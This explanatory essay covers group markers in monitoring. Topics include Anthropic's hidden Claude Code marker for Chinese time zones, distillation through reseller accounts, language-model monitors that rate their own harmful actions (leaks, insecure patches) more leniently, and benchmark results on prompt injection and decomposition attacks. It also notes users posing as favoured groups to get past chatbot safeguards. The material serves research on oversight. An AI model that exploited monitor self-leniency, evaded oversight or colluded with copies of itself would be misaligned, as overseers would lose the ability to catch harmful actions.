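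If the chatbot becomes more lenient towards lawyers, harmful users have a reason to claim to be lawyers too. Once all of them do, the likelihood ratio is 100/20, or 5, and the odds of harm among self-described lawyers rise to 5 to 99, a probability of about 4.8%. The claim is now evidence of harm, so real lawyers look more suspicious than users who said nothing about themselves. A model whose safety training contained many impostors could learn this pattern, which might explain the extra refusals in the legal study, although Kucherenko and colleagues did not test the cause.

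The same reasoning applies to ethnicity, politics or a favourite team. Li and colleagues warned that people could get around a chatbot's safeguards by posing as the kind of user it refuses least. A claim is better evidence when it is harder for a dishonest user to back up than for an honest one, for example when the provider checks a lawyer's licence with the body that issued it.

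## Time zones and proxy addresses as signs of account abuse

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models. At the end of June, developers discovered that Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, had for months secretly tagged some requests that came from computers set to Chinese time or passed through certain web addresses. An Anthropic engineer called the tagging an experiment to prevent copying and resale, and the company promptly withdrew it. A known reseller's address is close to direct evidence of resale, but a Chinese time zone is a group marker that covers a whole population.

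### Copying through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described three covert campaigns by competitors, totalling over 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had commented publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. Fortune (2026) asked where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported a larger accusation in June, involving more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

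Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It says the laboratories got access through resellers, which run large numbers of accounts and pass their customers' requests on to Claude. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers.

A single request from such a campaign can look harmless, like Anthropic's example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The evidence of copying is tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. Few honest customers behave like this, so the pattern is strong evidence whatever country it comes from.

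### Hidden punctuation in the date

A Reddit user called LegitMichel777 first exposed the marker. On 30 June another developer published the relevant code in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026). Claude Code adds a line with the current date to the instructions it sends to the model. If a user had set Claude Code to send requests anywhere other than Anthropic's official address, the program ran two checks before writing that line.

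One check looked for the two time-zone settings of mainland China, Shanghai and Urumqi. The other compared the proxy address with a list of domains and with eleven keywords linked to Chinese AI companies, such as "deepseek" and "zhipu". The program stored the domain list in scrambled form, and 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户*, put its length at 147 entries. A time-zone match changed the separators in the date, and an address match replaced the apostrophe in "Today's" with one of three near-identical characters. The user would see an ordinary date, while Anthropic could read the two results separately.

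According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, the check first appeared in a version released on 2 April, and the release notes did not mention it. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied on X that it was "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He added that the team had since introduced stronger protections, had for a while been meaning to remove the check, and would do so in the next day's release.

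AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026), a Reuters report, dates Shihipar's post to 30 June. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) confirmed the withdrawal on 1 July, while 杨 dates the release to 2 July, perhaps because of the time difference. The Washington Post (2026) also dates the start to March. An internal or limited trial could account for the gap between March and the 2 April release, but Shihipar did not explain it.

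### What happened to marked accounts

Outsiders know what Claude Code sent, but the code on a user's computer does not show whether Anthropic responded to a marker with a ban, a closer look or nothing. Thereallo inferred that the company's servers read the marker, which fits the purpose Shihipar gave. 屠 (2026), in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码*, observed that Anthropic neither disputed the technical findings nor explained its silence about the check. Malwarebytes noted that the company had not published a detailed account of the feature.

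Many users in China blamed the marker for a wave of bans in the same few days. Huxiu's *Anthropic偷偷在Claude Code中植入了隐形代码，只为识别中国用户* (2026) says its writer lost one of two paid accounts and thought almost every account in the country had been banned. The timing is weak evidence that the marker caused the bans, because Anthropic had other ways to find these users and other grounds for banning them. Its help page lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. The check also never ran for people who used Claude Code with the official address, so it cannot explain their bans.

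A Chinese time zone does not always lead to a ban, either. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Claude bans, describes a user whose computer is set to Shanghai time and to Chinese, and whose stored Claude profile places him in mainland China. His three accounts still worked when he told his story in October, but Anthropic had withdrawn the marker by then, so his case provides little evidence about marked accounts in the spring.

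It is also unclear how well the marker worked. The alleged Alibaba campaign took place entirely while the check was active, so the check did not prevent it. The check may have helped Anthropic detect the campaign, or the copiers may not have used Claude Code at all.

### A whole country and a single reseller

Some of the facts the checks recorded were much more valuable than others. The checks also had two purposes that are easy to confuse: to stop copying and resale, and to enforce Anthropic's ban on anyone in China using Claude.

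| Sign | Whom it covers | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese time zone | Most computers in mainland China | Being in an unsupported region |
| Address ending in .cn | Any gateway on China's national domain | A link to China |
| Address of a Chinese company | People who connect through that company | Use by a company that Anthropic does not serve |
| Address of a known reseller | That reseller's customers | Unauthorised resale |
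| Near-identical prompts from hundreds of accounts | Very few people other than copiers | Copying |

Only the last sign, which was not part of the marker, is good evidence of copying. The time zone is good evidence of location, although a traveller's laptop can stay on Chinese time abroad. The domain list was less precise than a list of resellers. Thereallo's excerpt includes several resellers, but also large companies such as Baidu and JD.com, as well as the entry "cn", which matches every address on China's national domain.

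Suppose that 1,000 people use Claude Code through a non-official address. Of these, 100 go through resellers and 900 connect in other ways, such as through an employer's gateway. If 80 of the 100 and 90 of the 900 are on Chinese time, the time-zone check flags 170 people, 47% of whom are resellers' customers. Now suppose that a list of reseller addresses correctly flags 50 of the 100 and wrongly flags one of the 900. Of the 51 people flagged, 98% are resellers' customers. The list misses 50 resellers' customers while the time-zone check misses 20, but a match on the list is much stronger evidence that someone is using a reseller.

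Even a perfect list of proxy addresses would not identify copiers, because most of a reseller's customers may be ordinary programmers who have no official way to buy access. Anthropic reported that one reseller mixed customers' requests with the copying.

### Bans and successful appeals

According to Anthropic's transparency page, the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the same period, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures cover bans for every reason, including misuse and breaches of the regional policy, and the page does not break them down by country or by the evidence behind each ban.

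About 10.6% of appeals succeeded. This isn't the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless accounts that Anthropic banned. The transparency page doesn't give the number of harmless accounts banned or the number left alone.

The success rate of appeals also doesn't measure the share of all bans that were mistakes, because there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and the people who appealed may differ from those who did not. Operators of fraudulent accounts may open new ones instead of appealing, and some wrongly banned users may give up. Successful appeals amount to 0.37% of all bans, but this is a minimum for the share of mistaken bans only if every overturned ban was a mistake. 袁 reports that users share template letters with invented explanations, so some successful appeals may have restored accounts that broke the rules.

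The 42,000 successful appeals are compatible with very different error rates. Suppose that Anthropic had 100 million harmless accounts. If 1% of the bans were wrong, it banned 114,000 harmless accounts, a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. If 10% were wrong, it banned 1.14 million, a rate of about 1.1%.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for the second half of 2025, a success rate of about 3.3%. By 袁's calculation, the number of bans then rose almost eightfold. The threefold rise in the success rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or received appeals from a different mix of people.

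Whether a ban is a mistake also depends on the rule it enforces. If Anthropic bans a programmer in Shanghai who has never copied anything, the ban is a false positive as a judgement about copying, but it is correct under the regional policy, so a fair review would uphold it.

### How ordinary users adapted

According to 袁, users in mainland China have spent years trying to look less suspicious. One man wrote to Claude only in English until his account had lasted for some time, then began using Chinese. Others worried about their time zone, system language, network or payment card, and some believed using Claude at five in the morning was dangerous.

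Much of this was guesswork. The man who had avoided Chinese eventually lost his account because Anthropic's system classified him as under 18. Another user opened a second account after a ban and lost it within a minute. He or she then got the first account back with an apology and used it without trouble on the same network and card. These users often could not tell which feature, if any, had mattered, unlike the terrorists in the airport model, who could learn the profile because its results were consistent.

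Their precautions still reduce the marker's value. In the example of 1,000 people, suppose that 60 of the 80 reseller customers on Chinese time hide their time zone, but only 10 of the 90 other people on Chinese time do, because they have less reason to worry. The time-zone check now marks 100 people, and only 20% of them use resellers, down from 47%. It misses 80 of the 100 reseller customers, up from 20.

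When ordinary users hide their location, they also make copiers harder to detect. Once many harmless users disguise their location to keep their accounts, a disguise is much weaker evidence of copying than it would be if only copiers used one, and a monitor that penalises it will catch more harmless users. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for government identity documents, which are harder to fake than a time zone, but sellers soon advertised accounts that they said had already passed the check.

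### Regional enforcement and its critics

Anthropic says it excludes China for national security reasons. It argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and that governments could use these models for surveillance and military purposes. If a laboratory releases such a model openly, nobody can control where it goes. Just Security also presents the copying as a security problem. It reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions too.

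A regional rule is also easier to enforce than a rule against copying alone, because Anthropic doesn't have to prove what each customer is doing, which is difficult when a reseller mixes everyone's requests. The policy protects Anthropic from competitors, so the company has a commercial motive, but enforcement also costs it money. According to Anthropic's share prospectus, which 袁 cites, 5% to 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found in breach of its rules. That is roughly $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion across all countries.

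There is also a case for secrecy, because a reseller's gateway sits between the user and Anthropic, and a reseller who knew about an openly labelled signal could remove it. When Anthropic described its newer defences in October, a Chinese blogger pointed out within four hours that the description also told ordinary users how to avoid a ban. 屠 reports that some developers thought the check differed little from the technical data most software collects.

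Critics reply that Claude Code requires more trust in its maker than most software does, because it can read a user's files and run commands. Thereallo did not consider the feature malicious and accepted that Anthropic had good reason to look for resellers, but would have preferred a documented signal. Thereallo argued that hiding it "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe".

*Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) reports that Alibaba cited "back-door risks" when it barred employees from using the tool at work, starting 10 July. The published code shows a hidden label, not a way for outsiders to control a computer. Alibaba had just been accused of copying, and it owns the newspaper that Shen writes for. Antiy, a Chinese security company, objects more broadly in *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line* that Anthropic cannot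 credibly act as the gatekeeper of AI security for humanity.

Documenting the time-zone check would not answer the objection to collective suspicion, because the check would still mark people for where they live. Thereallo argued that a serious adversary could easily defeat the check, so it "mostly punishes" ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate set-ups. "Punishes" goes too far, because nobody has established that a mark had consequences, and a developer outside China with an unlisted gateway got no mark. But people who see no reason to hide their time zone are the least likely to evade the check. Anthropic could answer that users in mainland China are breaking its regional rule anyway. That justifies treating the time zone as a sign of location, but not of copying.

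Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a narrower approach in a 2025 interview that 袁 recounts. He said AI companies could serve China for work such as drug research while restricting military uses. Companies would then have to judge what customers do rather than where they are.

Anthropic's newer defences against copying do more of this. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports early evidence that they have cut the data copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) explains that copiers most want the reasoning Claude writes before it answers. In Anthropic's tests, a model trained on full reasoning records scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. A classifier now looks for requests that try to extract this reasoning, and new API accounts can no longer edit the record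 of earlier exchanges.

These measures apply to customers in every country, much like better airport screening for every passenger. They also burden honest users. Some developers had to update their software, and customers now pay for requests that the classifier blocks, including those it blocks by mistake. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%.

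## Language-model monitors that judge by authorship

AI agents write code, send email and operate other software with little supervision, and developers often use a language model to check the agents' actions. Sometimes a model checks its own actions. Researchers reported in March 2026 that models rate an action as safer or more correct when the layout of the conversation implies that they took it themselves. The marker is the action's apparent author. Separately, models that compare answers can favour text from their own model family or in a certain style. Two recent benchmarks found that monitors' error rates vary widely, but neither tests for any of these effects.

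### Moving an action to another turn

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, some from the user and some its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) used this structure to change an action's apparent author without changing the action. In the baseline format, the action appeared in a user's turn at the start of a new conversation, and the model rated it. In the previous-turn format, the action appeared in the model's own previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced an action and rated it in one reply.

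The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, released in 2024 and 2025, on four main sets of tasks. In the first, models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated whether the patches were correct. In the second, they planted comments in the code that lured models into writing insecure patches, which the models then rated for risk. The third consisted of 200 ready-made computer-use scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. In the fourth, the model worked in a simulated company and could leak confidential documents by email.

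Software tests showed which patches in the first set worked, so the researchers could measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in the baseline format, its AUC was 0.99, meaning it ranked a working patch above a failing one in about 99 of 100 pairs. The AUC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, mainly because GPT-5 gave its failing patches higher ratings.

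In one test with planted comments, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch was presented as its own. The researchers kept only patches with vulnerabilities, so every approval was a missed vulnerability and the test could not measure false positives. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline format, but 0 when the leak was presented as the model's own action. Reversals in the other direction were a fifth to a tenth as common.

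Telling the model who wrote the action had little effect. When Khullar and colleagues kept the baseline format but said that the model itself or another model had written an insecure patch, each model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. Two later studies of stated authorship had similar results. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review an earlier verdict. Labelling that verdict as its own or another model's changed the results by at most 0.8 percentage points. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that none of five 2026 language models was biased towards an answer supposedly written by a famous model. An auditor who changed only the stated author would therefore miss self-attribution bias, much as name-swapping tests of chatbots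 miss the effect of dialect.

Giving the models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. The bias appeared in every model, but not on every task. When the models rated ready-made essays, for example, the average shift ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B, and seven of the ten models were harsher. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in long agent sessions is unknown.

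### Why tests on other models' actions mislead

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of actions from other models or people. This is convenient, but it can miss self-attribution bias, which is strongest when a model judges its own actions. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUC of 0.99 even when the format presented them as Claude's own. A developer who saw that result could reasonably conclude that the format was harmless, then deploy it with a model that checks its own work.

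The comparison changes the monitor as well as the author, so GPT-5 could be worse at rating patches, but its score of 0.99 in the baseline format makes that unlikely. The researchers also had models rate each other's patches, and the inflation was greatest when a model rated its own. The bias seems to require both a format that implies authorship and an action that the model produced, perhaps because the model somehow recognises its own work. However, ratings also shifted on the ready-made computer-use scenarios, which none of the tested models had written.

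The bias also makes it harder to choose a threshold. Suppose a monitor rates risk from 0 to 10 and flags anything above 6. In tests, its scores for other models' harmful actions are spread evenly between 5 and 10, so it catches 80% of them. If it rates its own harmful actions two points lower, it catches only the 40% that would otherwise have scored above 8. Lowering the threshold to 4 would bring the rate back to 80%. But if its scores for harmless actions have not also fallen, the monitor will also flag every harmless action that scores between 4 and 6. In the patch experiment, the ratings of bad patches moved more than those of good ones, so no change of threshold could fully repair the monitor.

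### Three biases that look alike

Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with two other biases that researchers have studied in language models used as judges, which usually compare two answers and choose the better one. The experiments differ in what they change:

| Bias | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring one's own action | Whether the action appears to be the judge's own | The action and the judge |
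| Favouring one's own model family | The judge's family | The answers |
| Favouring a style | Formatting, tone or confidence | The content, as far as possible |

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied the second bias by collecting 9,312 judgments from four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Every family judged every pairing of families in both orders, and no judge rated its own text.

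Judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, choosing them more often than judges from the other three families did. The difference was 3.4 percentage points for Llama, 7.6 for Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others can miss this bias, because the families' answers differ in quality. The Yi judge looked impartial by that measure, since it chose Yi's answers 49.7% of the time (counting a tie as half), but Yi's answers were the weakest in the study and the other families' judges chose them only 42.1% of the time.

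Familiar wording may explain much of this. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to it, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for other families' text. Adding predictability to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. Something else could make the same text both more predictable and more highly rated, so this does not establish a cause.

Other studies have found less family preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no significant family preference in Llama, Qwen or Sarvam judges. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, but a Qwen judge was 2.8% harsher on its own. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, provides the evidence closest to safety monitoring. It found no strong pattern of leniency when frontier models graded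 responses from their own families. Family preference therefore seems real in some older open models, but it is modest and may not extend to current models.

Style has had larger effects. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. An impartial judge would call each pair a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked markdown more often than plain prose by 76 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4 by 68 and GPT-4o by only 10. Because formatting can make text easier to read, two people also judged 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the five models.

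A confident tone has a smaller effect. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one answer more assertive shifted the outcome by 4 to 11 percentage points with an ordinary prompt. When Yin and colleagues made the wrong answer sound confident and the right one sound hesitant, Claude Opus 4.6 still chose correctly 99.0% of the time, and two open models did so about 92% of the time. They did not test a neutral tone, so it is unclear how many of the errors the tone caused.

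Judges don't always reward extra polish. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, padding an answer or rewriting it in an emotional tone lowered the accuracy of five 2026 judges on factual questions from 94–98% to 77–84%. These judges tended to mark padding down, so it lowered accuracy most when the better answer was padded. Some of the emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, which would partly justify marking them down.

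### Error rates on two benchmarks

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples. Each misbehaving response has a harmless counterpart for the same underlying task. The misbehaviour includes insecure code, giving in to a user's wrong suggestion, and gaming a test instead of solving the task. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54).

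The researchers also compared a prompt that asks only for a verdict with one that requires the monitor to quote evidence:

| Monitor | Misses: verdict only | Misses: with evidence | False alarms: verdict only | False alarms: with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

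Asking for evidence reduced misses in all four monitors, but it made flags from the first three less informative. Gemini's likelihood ratio, its detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate, fell from about 2.4 (85/36) to 1.6 (93/58). If 1% of actions were harmful, fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct with either prompt. Ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms, since many of the harmless samples deliberately resemble misbehaviour.

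Training a monitor on one kind of misbehaviour did not prepare it for others. Training on insecure code reduced a small Qwen model's miss rate for insecure code from 59% to zero, but the trained model missed 86% of cases of test-gaming in code.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 records of agents at work. The benchmark covers two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection, a harmful instruction reaches the agent through a tool result, such as an email. The results below are for monitors that run on Google's Gemma 4, with false positives capped at 10%. A flag is "in time" if it comes after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the attack is complete.

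| What the monitor judges | Decomposition: AUC | Decomposition: flagged in time | Injection: AUC | Injection: flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 0.960 | 17% | 0.521 | Cannot meet the cap |
| The agent's current action, with the conversation as context | 0.952 | 43% | 0.985 | 95% |

The first monitor does little better than chance on injections because the harmless records contain the same malicious instruction, which the agent refuses to follow. A monitor that looks for alarming content finds it in both cases. Judging the agent's action separates them, though not perfectly. In decomposition attacks where the agent refused the first harmful step, action-based monitors on most models still flagged 28% to 48% of cases. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives, but a platform looking for malicious users might find the flags useful.

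Neither benchmark varies authorship or style while holding behaviour fixed. Yang and colleagues vary the behaviour, and their prompts always attribute the response to "a student". GPT-4o-mini wrote some of their samples and was also one of the monitors, but they don't separate the main results by author. In the October benchmark, a single Gemma model wrote all the new agent messages. Other model families served as monitors to check that the results didn't depend on Gemma judging its own output, but this varies only the judge. A monitor that is more lenient when checking its own actions could therefore score well on both benchmarks.

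### How far the comparison with people holds

A model has no established claim to equal treatment by a monitor. If GPT-5 rates its own patches more generously than Claude's, neither model is wronged, whereas a toxicity classifier that over-flags African American English burdens the people who write it. Leniency towards a model can still harm people, for example when a monitor approves a leak of their data, but the harm comes from missing the leak, not from treating the models unequally. Style preferences are closer to the human cases, because a judge that favours markdown would also favour it over a person's plain prose, much as AI-text detectors can penalise certain ways of writing.

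The security flaw is the same as when monitors judge people, because the monitor gives weight to a marker that does not make an action safe. Self-monitoring is worse in one respect, because an attacker who hijacks an agent through a planted instruction does not have to change how they write to gain the monitor's trust, as the harmful senders in the two-language example did. The agent itself produces the harmful action, so the monitor treats the action as its own.

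The statistical defence of group markers is also weaker here. Language could improve predictions on the invented platform because base rates differed between language groups. When a model checks only its own actions, they all have the same author, so authorship has a likelihood ratio of 1 and cannot help distinguish good actions from bad ones.

Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to collusion, in which an AI system deliberately avoids reporting a copy of itself. They think their models are very unlikely to have been scheming, so a monitor's leniency towards itself is not good evidence of scheming. A lenient monitor can still be unsafe even if it isn't scheming.

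### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to copy the action into a user turn in a new conversation. GPT-5 reached its AUC of 0.99 on its own patches in this format, so a model can judge its own work well when the layout does not imply authorship. This takes more computation than asking a follow-up question in the same conversation, which can reuse the model's earlier processing of the text. A new conversation also doesn't hide familiar wording, so it may leave any family preference in place.

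Using a different model avoids self-attribution but introduces that model's own weaknesses. Miss rates varied so widely in *AutoMonitor-Bench* that a poor replacement could miss more than the original. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested nine models as judges and found that adding an auditor from the same family was not enough, and that the best auditor from another family depended on the bias. An operator therefore has to pay for a second model and test particular combinations of models.

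A panel with equal numbers of judges from each family reduces the influence of any one family. Awuni and colleagues found that when a judge shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. Their balanced panel needed eight judgments for each pair of answers because four judges each assessed the pair in both orders. Balance does not guarantee accuracy, since the panel agreed with human raters only 57.1% of the time when the raters agreed with each other.

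Better instructions can reduce some style effects. Yin and colleagues found that warning judges about fake citations raised accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 51.0% to 74.8% for Gemma 4. A similar warning about formatting made all three models slightly worse. Having the judge review its own verdict for bias improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias, but required additional passes through the model. For the misuse monitors, the instruction to judge the agent's current action greatly improved detection of injections and barely reduced AUC on decomposition attacks.

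## Fairness, accuracy and robustness as competing goals

Most repairs to a monitor that judges people have drawbacks, as do the remedies for lenient AI monitors. Part of the conflict is mathematical, because an imperfect monitor cannot in general give two groups with different base rates both equal error rates and equally reliable flags. If attackers can easily copy a group marker, they will move to the group in which the monitor misses the largest share of harm, so equal miss rates also improve security. If the marker is hard to copy, a monitor that uses it can stay accurate while treating harmless people unequally.

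### Why the fairness measures clash

The clash became widely known through COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that its high-risk ratings were right about equally often for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that this similarity made some imbalance in COMPAS's error rates unavoidable.

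The proof starts by counting flags. In a group of N cases with base rate p, a monitor correctly flags pN × (1 − miss rate) cases and wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR, where FPR is the false-positive rate. Write PPV for the share of flags that are right. The ratio of wrong flags to right ones is then

(1 − PPV)/PPV = [(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × (1 − miss rate)]

Solving for the false-positive rate gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − miss rate)

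By Bayes' rule, if two groups have the same PPV and the same miss rate, their false-positive rates must differ in proportion to their odds of harm, p/(1 − p), where p is the share of cases in the group that are harmful. The only exceptions are a monitor that never flags a harmless case and one that never catches a harmful case. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so with equal PPV and equal miss rates, the false-positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times as high.

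Chouldechova's proof concerns a single threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves, involving three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the group's members with a score of 0.3 are harmful. The average score of harmless people must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of harmful people.

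Call those two averages x and y. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

If p differs between the groups but x and y do not, the equation can hold for both only when y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. Otherwise the base rates must be equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a monitor can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human judges as much as to software, but it does not establish which condition to give up.

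On the invented two-language platform, the odds of harm are 1 to 999 in language A and 1 to 99 in language B. If miss rates and the reliability of flags are equal across the languages, the false-positive rate in B must be about ten times that in A. Suppose the operator wants to catch 80% of harm in both languages and wants 20% of flags to be correct. The formula then gives a false-positive rate of 0.32% in A and 3.2% in B. The platform's content test has a false-positive rate of 2% in both, so the operator would need a test with about a sixth of that rate in A and would have to add false flags on purpose in B. Nobody would choose that, so in practice operators give up either equal error rates or equally reliable flags.

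### Drivers who respond to searches

Both proofs treat the base rate as fixed. Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, modelled police searches in which it changes, because drivers consider the chance of a search before they carry drugs. A driver gains u from carrying drugs if there is no search and loses j if there is one. If police search with probability γ, the driver is indifferent when

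γ(−j) + (1 − γ)u = 0, or γ = u/(u + j)

In the model, carrying drugs breaks even at a search rate of 10% for a group with a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, and at 20% for a group with a gain of 10 and a loss of 40. If police search a group less often than its break-even rate, everyone in it carries drugs, and if they search more often, nobody does. Police want to make arrests, and each search has a cost, t, measured as a share of the value of an arrest. They search whichever group is more likely to be guilty until the share of guilty drivers falls to t in every group.

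Unprejudiced police would therefore search some groups more than others but find drugs equally often in each. If police find drugs less often in one group, they are searching it on weaker grounds, which is prejudice under the model. Knowles and colleagues applied this test to 1,582 searches on Interstate 95 in Maryland between 1995 and 1999. About 63% of the drivers searched were Black, although an earlier study had estimated that 18% of motorists on the road were Black. In the December 1999 version of the paper, police found drugs in 34% of searches of Black drivers, 32% of searches of white drivers and 11% of searches of Hispanic drivers. The rates for Black and white drivers are statistically indistinguishable, which is consistent with unprejudiced police who maximise arrests. The lower rate for Hispanic drivers suggests prejudice against them, though it is based on only 97 searches.

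The test is attractive because it does not require researchers to know everything the officer saw. But it depends on a model in which, oddly, the share of guilty drivers is the same among those police search and those they don't. That would mean that about a third of all drivers on the highway carried drugs. Harcourt points out in *Against Prediction* that the success rate of searches is normally much higher than the rate of offending, because police pick out likely offenders. Dharmapala and Ross (2003) generalised the model, and their version leaves open whether police were prejudiced against Black drivers. Persico and Todd (2008) defended the test with Maryland data in *Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Motor-Vehicle Searches*.

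Even if police are unprejudiced, innocent drivers in the more heavily searched group are searched more often. Knowles and colleagues called this unfair and derived a simple formula for how many extra searches equal search rates would require, though they did not estimate the number from data. In their simplest case, police must search everyone at the higher rate to keep offending at the same level. If the two groups' original rates are 10% and 20%, and 60% of drivers belong to the first group, this adds six searches per 100 drivers. According to the abstract of the December version, colour-blind searches can also be more efficient. In the model, this happens when the heavily searched group is too small for its offending alone to justify searching everyone at the higher rate.

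Later evidence suggests that fairness can require almost no loss of efficiency. Feigenberg and Miller (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Cannot Be Justified by Efficiency*, compared state troopers in Texas who search at different rates. Troopers' search rates were unrelated to the share of their searches that found contraband, so extra searches did not appear to be less productive. Feigenberg and Miller concluded that troopers could search all racial groups equally often without searching more overall or finding contraband less often. Their estimate holds drivers' behaviour fixed, so it does not account for how drivers might respond.

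### When one group responds less than another

Harcourt mainly objects that police who maximise arrests may increase crime. When police move searches from one group to another, offending falls in the second group and rises in the first. If the second group responds less strongly to policing than the first, the rise is larger than the fall.

Suppose a town has 8,000 drivers in a majority group, of whom 5% offend, and 2,000 in a minority group, of whom 10% offend. Police make 1,000 searches, choosing drivers at random within each group, and then move 200 of these searches from the majority to the minority. Raising the search rate by one percentage point lowers the offending rate by 0.4 points in the majority and 0.2 points in the minority.

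| | Equal search rates | After profiling |
|---|---|---|
| Search rate, majority and minority | 10% and 10% | 7.5% and 20% |
| Offenders in the majority | 400 | 480 |
| Offenders in the minority | 200 | 160 |
| Offenders in total | 600 | 640 |
| Offenders whom police find | 60 | 68 |

Police find more offenders, but the town has more crime. An agency that judged itself by successful searches would count this as an improvement. The statistician Shalizi relates the argument to the *Carnival Booth* analysis of airports, but notes that Harcourt's version needs no planning or coordination. People only have to respond a little to the chance of being caught.

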